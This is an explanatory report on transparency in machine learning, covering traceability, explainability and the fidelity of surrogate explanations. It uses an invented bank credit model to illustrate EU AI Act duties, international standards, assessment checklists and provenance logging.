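# Transparency in machine learning: traceability, explainability and the fidelity of explanations

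## Three things that transparency can mean

Transparency in machine learning is the degree to which people can find out how a machine-learning system was made, how it behaves and why it produced a given output. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to estimate the risk of disease, and courts in the United States use them to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that transparency is among the most common principles in published codes of AI ethics. The word covers at least three separate properties. A system has traceability when records let someone reconstruct how people made and used it. It has explainability when the people concerned can understand it. An explanation of the system has fidelity when it matches what the system does. A system can have any one of these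 and lack the others, so a listener learns very little from hearing only that a model is "transparent".

### Models, pipelines and black boxes

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as an applicant's income and debts, into an output, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. A training procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Training is one step in a series called the pipeline, which *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) divides into six stages. Developers collect data, clean them, choose or construct the inputs, train the model, test it, and use it on new cases. The stages depend on one another, so a careless choice in cleaning the data can lead to a biased prediction much later.

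A black box is a model whose workings an observer cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two reasons for this: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. Publishing the code would open a secret model to inspection, but it would not help much with one that is too complicated.

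Some models are simple enough for a person to read directly. A small decision tree, for instance, is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. For a black box, developers often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is finished. A common kind is the surrogate, a second and usually simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first. Many researchers call the surrogate itself "the explanation". Mittelstadt finds this confusing and prefers to treat a surrogate as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original model.

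### The loan model

An invented case will serve throughout. A bank has data on 80,000 past loans, with forty facts about each borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. From these data its analysts train a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each one fitted to correct the errors that the earlier trees left over. With 600 trees, the score of an applicant x is

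f(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₆₀₀(x),

and the bank refuses anyone whose score falls below a cut-off. Any single tree is easy to read. Nobody can hold 600 of them in mind and see how they combine, so the model is a black box even to the analysts who built it. To applicants it is a secret as well, because the bank does not publish it.

A bank refuses a woman's loan application. It could show two things. The first is a set of records: archived copies of the training data, the code, dated versions of the model and a log of every score. The second is a surrogate, a short decision tree that the analysts fitted to the model's own decisions. The tree checks whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, and then whether the applicant missed a payment in the past two years. The woman's debts are 45% of her income and she missed one payment, so the tree outputs "refuse".

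The bank may not have needed 600 trees. Rudin argues that on tabular data with meaningful inputs, boosted trees and deep neural networks often predict no better than much simpler models, and would have the bank use a model that people can read. The bank has kept its boosted trees, so it matters how useful its records and surrogate are.

The short tree is a global explanation: it describes the model's behaviour across all applicants. A local explanation covers a single decision, for example "in this case the missed payment lowered the score more than anything else". Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) observe in *How do I fool you?* that local explanations suit a decision maker who intends to review every case, while global ones suit somebody who has to check a model before it goes into service. A local explanation need not list every step, since one decisive input can be enough, but it applies only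 to a narrow range of cases. For an applicant with twice the income, the missed payment might hardly have mattered.

Following the woman's path through the global surrogate tree can give a wrong local explanation, even if the tree fits the model well on average. The tree may reach "refuse" because of her debts when the model's 600 trees lowered her score mainly because of a short employment history. For another applicant, the tree may reach "accept" when the model refused.

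### What each property relates, and what counts as evidence

Traceability relates records to events. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, distinguish it conceptually from explainability because it concerns whether somebody can reconstruct how a pipeline actually used its data. To test the loan model's traceability, an auditor would pick a past refusal and find the model version used, the data and code behind it, and the applicant's stored inputs. The auditor would then rerun the model and compare the new score with the logged one. A match is good evidence of traceability, and a missing version is evidence against it. The auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has tampered with the log. According to Chen and colleagues, people can edit, delete or regenerate ordinary logs after training without leaving evidence, so their system stores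 a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs where the developer cannot replace it undetected.

Explainability concerns whether a person understands an account of the model, so the evidence has to come from people. Researchers can give loan officers the short tree and ask them to predict the model's decisions on new applicants. This ability is called simulatability. The result depends on who takes the test. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers may want an elaborate explanation while its driver needs a short one. Asking people whether they liked an explanation gives much weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues cite research in which satisfaction depended largely on how long users took to respond and had no clear relation to accuracy.

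Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model's behavior. Analysts can measure it without test subjects or an archive by running the model and the surrogate on the same new applicants and counting how often the two agree. If they agree on 9,400 out of 10,000 applicants, fidelity is 94%. Whether the applicants later repaid does not affect this figure, so a surrogate that copies the model's mistakes has higher fidelity than one that corrects them.

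An explanation can also look foolish but describe the model correctly. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlighted the background would fit badly with medical knowledge, yet it would be accurate about this flawed classifier. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and it is not evidence that the explanation matches the model. Fidelity is also limited, because two models can agree on every output for different reasons. Faithfulness is whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

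### Three hard cases

The three properties come apart in practice, as the following cases illustrate.

| Case | Traceability | Explainability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network with perfect logs | High: outsiders can retrace the training | Low: nobody can follow how the parameters yield an output | Nothing to measure until someone offers an explanation |
| A three-line formula fitted to data of unknown origin | Low: nobody can establish where the data came from | High: a reader can work it out by hand | Complete: the formula is its own explanation |
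| The loan model with a badly fitted tree, wrong about one applicant in three | High: the bank kept full records | The tree is clear, but part of what readers learn from it is false | Low: 67% agreement |

Some open language models, which are neural networks that generate text, closely resemble the first case. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a release that includes all the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and the actual text used to train the base model. The source pool for the first phase alone holds 9 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a more recent model whose developers likewise offer all of its training datasets for download, in reproducible versions, and publish checkpoints from the later stages of training so that outsiders can inspect the model's lineage.

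Somebody with enough computing power could retrace much of this work and still be unable to say why the model produced one word rather than another. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training transfers what is in the data into the parameters, but the parameters do not by default link back to the data. It adds that researchers can investigate where a model stores particular knowledge only if its developers disclose both parameters and sources. Good records therefore make it possible to study such a model, but do not by themselves explain its outputs. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside their models, and found that none of those it examined contained any information on explainability.

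A working model can be short enough for anybody to check line by line. Rudin presents three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, that predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in American courts that uses more than 130 factors. But such rules do not show where the training data came from, and sometimes nobody knows. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from the data-sharing site Kaggle. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and could not verify that either dataset was authentic. They also found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models on the two datasets, and evidence that three of the models were used in clinical practice.

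Some researchers who used the stroke data did name a source, but their answers differed. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) lists clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and the electronic health records of a consulting firm. One author, when challenged, replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset, which shows only that it is popular. *Scientific Reports* has retracted three of the papers because their authors could not show where the data came from or that they were accurate. A three-line formula fitted to the stroke data would be easy for a doctor to apply at the bedside, but the doctor could not know whether the patients in the data were real.

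In the third case, the bank's records are in order and its short tree is easy to follow, but the tree's answer differs from the model's for a third of applicants. Someone who relies on the tree may spend a year bringing their debts below 40% of income, only to be refused again because the model put more weight on something else. A clear explanation can make this problem worse because it encourages people to trust it. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that experts in law and criminal justice were far more likely to trust a classifier that used race and gender when they saw an explanation that left both out.

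This last case also shows that the properties are not fully independent. A person who studies a wrong tree understands the tree but misunderstands the model, so explainability in the full sense requires some fidelity. Fidelity does not require explainability, since an exact copy of the 600 trees would have a fidelity of 100% but would not help anyone understand the model. Explanation can also depend on traceability. Mittelstadt notes that nobody can compute an explanation after the model has produced its output unless the right data was recorded.

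### Where the words come from

Traceability is an engineering term for following a part or a requirement through production. Specialists in data management developed the related idea of provenance, a record of what a dataset, model or output was made from, and by which step, by whom and when it was made. Provenance is a fairly young research subject. Hohensinner and colleagues mention a 2005 survey that still described the field as exploratory.

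Explainability comes from research on intelligible programs. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Learned models have no such rules, so researchers had to treat intelligibility as a goal in its own right. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) names predictive accuracy and comprehensibility as separate criteria for judging a learned model.

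The idea of fidelity came from attempts to extract readable rules from neural networks, which *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) dates to the late 1980s. In 1995 Andrews and colleagues listed accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility as separate qualities of extracted rules, according to *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019). Shortly afterwards, Craven and Shavlik introduced Trepan in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. This algorithm queries a trained network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. On a set of heart-disease cases, the tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the time. The tree classified 81.8% of the cases correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network. Trepan needs only a model's outputs, so the bank's analysts could apply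 it to their 600 trees.

Authors have never agreed on what these words mean. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" only for questions about how people design, test and govern a system, and "interpretability" for questions about how the model works. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) recounts that an expert group of the European Union instead made traceability and explainability two parts of transparency. Hohensinner and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as the active production of reasons. The confusion is worst around fidelity. Yang and colleagues define it as a degree of faithfulness, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, finds that authors often use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably.

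From here on, "transparency" is the umbrella term, and "traceability" and "explainability" keep the senses given above. "Fidelity" means only that a surrogate's predictions agree with those of the model it explains. "Faithfulness" means that an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. This report uses "faithfulness" for that property even where a cited author calls it "fidelity".

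## How guidelines, law and standards define transparency

Each research paper can define transparency for itself, but a bank that must comply with a transparency rule needs to know which meaning the rule-makers intended. European rule-makers have mostly meant good records, explanations that people can follow, and notices that an AI system is involved. They have written far less about whether an explanation must accurately describe the model.

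### The 2019 guidelines and recital 27

The European definition of transparency comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which make transparency one of seven requirements for a trustworthy system, alongside others such as human oversight and accountability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of independent experts appointed by the Commission, presented the final text in April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft.

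The experts divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. For traceability, developers should document the datasets, how they gathered and labelled the data, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. These records let people find out why a decision was wrong and prevent the same mistake. Explainability covers the human choices around a system as well as its technical workings, so an organisation should be able to explain why it uses the system and how far the output influences its decisions. Anyone whose life the system significantly affects should be able to demand an explanation suited to their expertise. Communication requires telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what it can and cannot do.

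This is a broader idea of explainability than most data scientists have. A perfect explanation of how the bank's 600 trees produced the score would not tell the woman who was refused a loan whether a loan officer could have overruled it. The guidelines also assume that developers may have to trade off accuracy against explainability. Rudin disputes this for data like the bank's.

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and adopted this vocabulary in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties themselves. *Recital 27* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". It omits the word "communication" but keeps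 its substance: people should know when they are interacting with an AI system, deployers (the organisations that use a system) should be told its capabilities and limits, and affected persons should be told their rights.

The same recital describes the expert group's principles as non-binding and does not specify how much traceability is "appropriate". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's formal definitions in a marked-up copy of the law. They cover terms such as "training data" and "deployer" but not transparency, traceability or explainability, so any legal force these last three terms have comes from particular articles.

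### Article 13: what a deployer must be able to interpret

Article 13 covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The article places duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the text with the 2026 amendments, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

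Most of the article lists what those instructions must contain. The provider must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the circumstances that could make it less accurate, and the foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the provider must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people and what data went into it. Where relevant, the instructions must tell deployers how to collect and read the logs that Article 12 requires. The provider must describe the system's technical means of giving information "relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable", and the same qualification applies to information that helps deployers interpret the output.

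If the bank had bought its loan model from a software company, the company would be the provider and the bank the deployer. A loan officer who sees a score of 540 should be able to learn from the instructions what the score predicts and how often the prediction is wrong. "Interpret" may mean little more here than reading the score correctly. Another introductory paragraph, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, goes further and says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. An officer can know what a score of 540 predicts without knowing how the model's 600 trees produced it, and the binding wording seems to require only that the officer can read the score.

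The bank built the model itself, so it is both provider and deployer, and its analysts would write the instructions for their own colleagues. The woman who was refused a loan has no rights under Article 13, regardless of who built the model.

### Article 86: what a refused applicant can demand

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

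The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a system for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, which is probably not hard to satisfy because it depends on their own view. A refusal of credit based on a model's score is close to a textbook case.

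To explain the role of the system, the bank would have to tell the woman whether it refused her based on the score alone or an officer reviewed the case. To explain the main elements of the decision, it would have to tell her which facts mattered most. If an officer had refused her partly because a document was missing, that would belong in the explanation too, even though the model didn't use that information. The bank has to explain its own decision, and it has to explain the model only to the extent that the model affected that decision.

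The word "meaningful" can be read broadly or narrowly. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people must learn enough under Article 86 to challenge a decision effectively. On this view, the content of an explanation matters as well as its clarity. If the bank tells the woman that her debts were too high when her short employment history actually lowered the score, she will dispute the debt figure instead of the employment history.

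Article 86 does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, and it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Data protection law already gives people a right to information about automated decisions, a right the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit score. Article 86 may therefore add most where a person uses a score to make the final decision.

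### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the core rules on high-risk systems, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and include Article 13. For the uses in Annex III, it delays those rules by 16 months from the original date of 2 August 2026. According to the preamble, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were prepared late and national authorities were set up slowly.

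Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change. The amended clause on dates, reproduced in full in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets that day as the general date and lists exceptions, which do not include Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also treats the deferral as confined to Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same August date. The Article 50 duties to inform people that an AI system is involved started on the same day, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm.

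| Duty under the AI Act | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50: tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | People who interact with it | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86: explain an individual decision | The affected person | 2 August 2026, subject to the doubts below |
| Article 13, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | The deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for regulated products such as medical devices | The deployer | 2 August 2028 |

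An applicant refused credit has formally had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but it is less clear whether she can use it yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could answer that Annex III already names credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 when they rewrote the timetable if they had wanted to delay it.

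The rule on older systems is a bigger obstacle. Under Article 111, as the European Parliament and Council amended it, the Regulation applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. "Operator" includes deployers, and the wording covers the whole Regulation, not just Chapter III. Read literally, it would free the bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps its present model unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have no such open-ended exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. An applicant whom a bank refuses in December 2026 probably has a safer claim under data protection law.

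### International standards and the NIST principles

The international standards are voluntary, though a contract or a regulator can require compliance. ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which sets out basic vocabulary for AI, defines a system as transparent when appropriate information about it is available to the relevant people. That information can include the system's limitations, design choices and data sources. The standard defines explainability separately, as a system's ability to express the important factors that influenced a result in a way humans can understand.

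This definition of explainability requires the factors to be ones that influenced the result. A tree that attributes the score to the woman's debts when her employment history determined it does not meet the definition, even if people can follow the tree easily. The vocabulary thus builds a degree of faithfulness into explainability, whereas Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful". The vocabulary gives no method for checking whether the factors are the right ones.

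Two newer documents from the same bodies each expand on one entry. ISO/IEC 12792:2025 is a taxonomy of the information that an organisation can disclose about a system's context of use, the system itself, its models and its datasets. It gives buyers and sellers common names for these items and relates the items to the needs of different groups. For the loan model, the dataset items would include where the 80,000 past loans came from. A complete set of items would help an auditor a great deal but would not tell the applicant why she was refused.

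ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes explainability methods and gives guidance on which ones suit the aims of different groups, from policy makers to end users, at each stage of a system's life. It is a technical specification (TS), a form that ISO uses for subjects still under development. The bank could use the specification to choose between a global tree and local explanations, but it does not set a minimum standard that explanations must meet.

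The United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closest to making the match between explanation and model a requirement in its own right. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report also known as NIST IR 8312, proposed these principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
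- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The principle of "explanation" requires only that reasons exist, so a system can satisfy it with a bad explanation. The next two principles cover quality. "Meaningful" corresponds to explainability, and Phillips and colleagues accept that the same explanation can be meaningful to an engineer and useless to a customer. "Explanation accuracy" corresponds broadly to fidelity, but its wording refers to the reason for the output, so it is strictly closer to faithfulness.

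Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. They noted in 2021 that researchers had established measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

The four NIST principles are not legally binding, though separate rules require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The principles also do not cover traceability, so a developer could satisfy all of them after deleting the training data. The European guidelines include a full paragraph on records but no principle on the accuracy of explanations.

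### Whether European law requires fidelity

The central provisions of the European texts call for explanations without setting any measure of fidelity. The 2019 guidelines call for explanations that are timely and suited to the audience, recital 27 for "appropriate" explainability, and Article 86 for "clear and meaningful" explanations. None of these gives a method for comparing an explanation with the model, or a level of agreement that the explanation must reach.

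Article 13 requires the provider to report accuracy metrics for the system, but not for its explanations. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which for the loan model is to score applicants. A software company that sold the bank such a model could report in detail how well the scores predict repayment and attach a tree that was wrong about one applicant in three, without ever measuring the tree's accuracy.

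Not every explanation would satisfy the law. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "correct", and a company that presented the 67% tree as the way its model decides would struggle to show that they were. Article 86 entitles the applicant to the main elements of the decision taken. If the bank cites her debts when the decision depended on her employment history, it has not given her those elements. A court could reach this conclusion without statistics if someone could prove what the model had done.

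The Omnibus adds a firmer duty, owed to a regulator. It gives the Commission's AI Office power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them, and to fine companies that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. During an inspection, the office can impose daily penalties until it gets correct answers. These powers mainly cover systems that a company or group builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would supervise the bank's boosted trees. The Omnibus sets no standard for how closely an explanation must match the system it explains, even where the AI Office is in charge.

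Technical standards could still provide a way to measure transparency. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers, so a standard can turn a vague word into a concrete test. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, lists a relevant draft in its non-binding guide to transparency, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft was still under development when AESIA wrote the guide, before the Omnibus had passed.

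The criticism is right that the provisions on explanations contain no metric, threshold or test procedure, although they do give a court some grounds for rejecting a false explanation. A fixed threshold might not help applicants much. If the law required 90% agreement, a tree with 94% would pass, and the bank could still give it to the 6% of applicants for whom it was wrong. Such a figure suits Article 13, where a deployer needs to know how reliable an explanation tool is in general. Article 86 concerns one person's refusal, and an average over 10,000 other people is weak evidence about a single case.

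### From definitions to checklists

Most organisations encounter these definitions as a list of questions. The expert group included an assessment list in its 2019 guidelines and tested it from June to December 2019 through a survey, interviews with selected organisations and an online forum. In July 2020 the group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

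On traceability, ALTAI asks whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a given decision and which model or rules led to that decision, and whether its logging is adequate. On explainability, it asks whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the decisions. On communication, it asks whether chatbot users know that they are talking to a machine, and whether the organisation informs users of the system's purpose, criteria and limitations.

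Neither question on explainability concerns whether the explanation was right. Both refer to users, so if the bank takes its users to be the loan officers, it can answer yes to both without telling applicants anything. The 2019 trial version was more demanding in one respect, because it included a question on whether developers had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. Rudin would want to ask the bank more or less the same thing, but the final questions on explainability leave it out.

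Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems takes a more elaborate approach in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors. Its chapter on transparency has four risk areas: transparency for users and affected persons; transparency for experts; auditability, which is close to traceability; and "control of dynamics", which concerns changes over time. Separating experts from affected persons is useful because the bank's analysts might be content with a technical description that no applicant could follow.

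In each area of the catalogue, the developer analyses the risk, sets objectives and states criteria for achieving them. The developer then describes the measures taken, under separate headings for the data, the AI component, its embedding in the surrounding system, and its operation. The sequence ends with an overall assessment. The bank could set the objective of giving applicants correct reasons, with the criterion that the tree agree with the model on at least 95% of new cases. An auditor could then check a figure, which a plain yes to an ALTAI question would not provide. However, the result depends on the criterion, and a developer could choose one that is easy to meet.

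Checklists are the most common way of assessing transparency in the research literature too. Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 28 studies that proposed or applied an evaluation method. Nine used checklists, including ALTAI. Five relied on expert judgement of scenarios, four on the output of explanation tools, and four on surveys. Three combined several measurements into an index, two calculated weighted scores, and one used a rating scale. Karanxha and Ofem conclude that checklists structure a discussion but rarely quantify transparency in a way that others could reproduce or compare.

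Only six of the review's 28 studies involved stakeholders such as clinicians or end users, and only four tied specific legal obligations to particular evidence and scores. Far more referred to law or ethics in general terms, but the review is inconsistent about how many: it gives 19 studies in one place, while the numbers in another add up to 24.

Karanxha and Ofem's review is a reasonable guide to what people do under the name of transparency, but a poor guide to how often those people test explanations. Karanxha and Ofem examined 542 of nearly 60,000 search results because they stopped each search after ten irrelevant results in a row. They also excluded studies that dealt only with explainability and never mentioned transparency, which would rule out much of the research that measures fidelity.

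Some of the methods they found do produce numbers, such as the Visibility Index Score, which rates the quantity, freshness and accuracy of the documentation along a pipeline. The score still depends on a reviewer's judgement. Because it measures only documentation, a bank with excellent records could score highly even if its explanations were poor.

Suppose the bank uses ALTAI to assess its badly fitted tree. It ticks the boxes on traceability because it has kept full records, and those on explainability because it has shown the tree to its loan officers, who say in a survey that they understand it. The bank has answered every question truthfully, even though the tree is wrong about one applicant in three.

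The ticks still have some value. Each records that somebody at the bank declared, on a certain date, that a practice existed. An auditor can ask to see the log behind the declaration and hold that person to account if there is none. A box the bank cannot tick may reveal a missing log before an applicant needs it. But a tick does not show how well the practice works, or whether it continued after the model was next retrained. Karanxha and Ofem found that most methods assess a system at a single point in time.

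With little extra work, the bank could make its answers far more informative by attaching a result to each one. For the question about tracing decisions, it could file a past refusal that an auditor had successfully rerun. For the question about explaining decisions, it could report that the tree agreed with the current version of the model on 6,700 of 10,000 recent applicants, a rate low enough that most people would untick the box.

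## Traceability: recording and checking the steps

The bank can rerun a past refusal only if it kept the right records. Suppose the loan model gave the woman a score of 540 in March, below the cut-off of 580, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal the same morning. An auditor reconstructing the decision a year later needs nine records, some of which the bank had to make long before the woman applied.

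| Record | In this case | What the auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Third edition of the file of 80,000 loans | Tell which past loans shaped the model |
| Cleaning steps | Fill blank fields, remove duplicates | See why a stored value differs from the form |
| Code | Exact revisions of the cleaning, training and scoring programs | Repeat any step |
| Settings | 600 trees, each at most six questions deep | Rebuild the same kind of model |
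| Random seed | 20417 | Get the same 600 trees again |
| Model version | 7 | Know which model scored her |
| Input | The forty values that the model received | Rerun the score |
| Output | 540, "refuse" | Check the rerun against anything |
| Human action | Officer confirmed the refusal at 09:40 | Tell whether a person reviewed the case |

The random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of pseudo-random choices. Boosted-tree programs often fit each tree to a random part of the data, so the same data and code can produce a slightly different model if the seed changes.

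The auditor could attempt two reruns. Repeating the score requires only the saved model, the scoring code and the forty inputs, and it shows whether model 7 gives this woman 540. Rebuilding model 7 from the raw loans also requires the first five records, and only this rerun can show that the model came from the data the bank names. A link to the data is a poor substitute for a copy because, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, data sources change over time and earlier versions may become inaccessible.

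### The refusal as a provenance graph

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a common vocabulary for such records. It has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a model or a score. An activity, such as a training run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an activity. Named relations connect them: an activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and an activity "was associated with" an agent.

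Here is the woman's refusal in those terms, traced backwards from the decision, with the agents in brackets:

```
refusal
└─ generated by: officer's review  (loan officer)
   └─ used: score of 540
      └─ generated by: scoring run  (bank's scoring service)
         ├─ used: her forty inputs
         │  └─ generated by: input preparation
         │     ├─ used: application form
         │     └─ used: cleaning code, version 14
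         └─ used: model, version 7
            └─ generated by: training run  (analyst)
               ├─ used: training code, settings, random seed
               └─ used: cleaned loans
                  └─ generated by: cleaning run  (analyst)
                     ├─ used: raw loans, third edition
                     └─ used: cleaning code, version 14
```

Suppose the woman objects that she has worked for the same employer for six years. The auditor queries the graph for the origin of the input for her length of employment and finds that the scoring run used a value of 0. Version 14 of the cleaning code had produced that value from her form during input preparation. The box on the form is blank, and version 14 replaces blanks with 0, so the model scored her as if she had just started her job.

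The auditor can enter six years and rerun model 7. If the score rises to 601, the refusal depended on a clerical error, which the auditor found without having to understand the model's 600 trees. An explanation of the model would probably have missed the error, because "short employment history" would accurately describe why the model scored her low even though her employment history was not short.

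### What an auditor can measure

Completeness is the share of the required records that exist. An auditor could pick 200 refusals and count how many have all nine. The sample should come from the letters the bank sent, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any decision that nobody logged.

The granularity of provenance is the size of the smallest item it can track, which may be a whole dataset, one record, or one value in a record. The query about the woman's employment needed provenance for a single value. With dataset-level provenance, the auditor would have learned only that her inputs came from the form through version 14, and would have had to read the code to work out the rest.

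Detail of this kind need not take much space. Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, describe a system that keeps a table of ones and zeros for each preparation step, where a one means that a given output row came from a given input row. The system can trace a row through the whole pipeline by chaining the tables together. For steps that rearrange the columns, it also keeps a short string of bits recording which input columns produced which output columns, so it can derive the provenance of a single value without storing it. They tested the system on a pipeline that prepares 1,000 German credit records for predicting who is a suitable borrower. The provenance took 0.36 MB, against 187.38 MB for an earlier method. The provenance may be incomplete when a step creates new rows, as some developers do to balance a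 dataset, because the system records a source for those rows only if it can establish one.

Integrity means that the records have not changed since they were made. Reproducibility means that someone who follows the records gets the same result. For the woman's score the match should be exact, but for a retrained model the auditor may have to accept small differences, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Older software can also stop working on newer systems. Belhajjame and colleagues, for example, could not run MLInspect, an earlier provenance tool, on a recent version of Python. A bank that archives its own code but not the software it depends on may find in a few years that it cannot run its model, even though its records are complete.

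The last thing to measure is how much computing time and storage the records need, which depends heavily on their level of detail. Recording each training run takes almost none of either, but a record of how each of 80,000 loans affected the model in each round of training can be much larger than the model.

### FG-Trac: a log for every training example

The system that Chen and colleagues built, called FG-Trac, aims at fine granularity and integrity together. It follows each training example, or sample, through the pipeline and writes five logs:

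1. The user mapping log replaces each person's identifier with a hash, a fixed-length string that a mathematical function computes from the original. Any change to the original gives a different hash.
2. The training role log records whether developers used the sample to train the model, to tune it or to test it.
3. The modality attention log, which is optional, covers models that combine several kinds of data, such as brain scans and clinical facts. It records how much weight the model gave to each kind.
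4. The sample contribution log holds an estimate of how much each training sample helped or hindered the model on other samples.
5. The training action log records times, computing costs, model versions and major events, and ties the other four to a particular run.

The bank could adopt the first, second and fifth logs with little change. The third is not useful for a model that uses only one kind of data. The fourth needs some mathematics.

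During training, a model's loss ℓ measures how wrong it is on a given sample. The gradient ∇ℓ is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. FG-Trac saves a few checkpoints during training, and θ_c stands for the parameters at checkpoint c. The influence of training sample sⱼ on a target sample sᵢ is then

I(sⱼ → sᵢ) = Σ_c ∇ℓ(θ_c, sᵢ) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, sⱼ),

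where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

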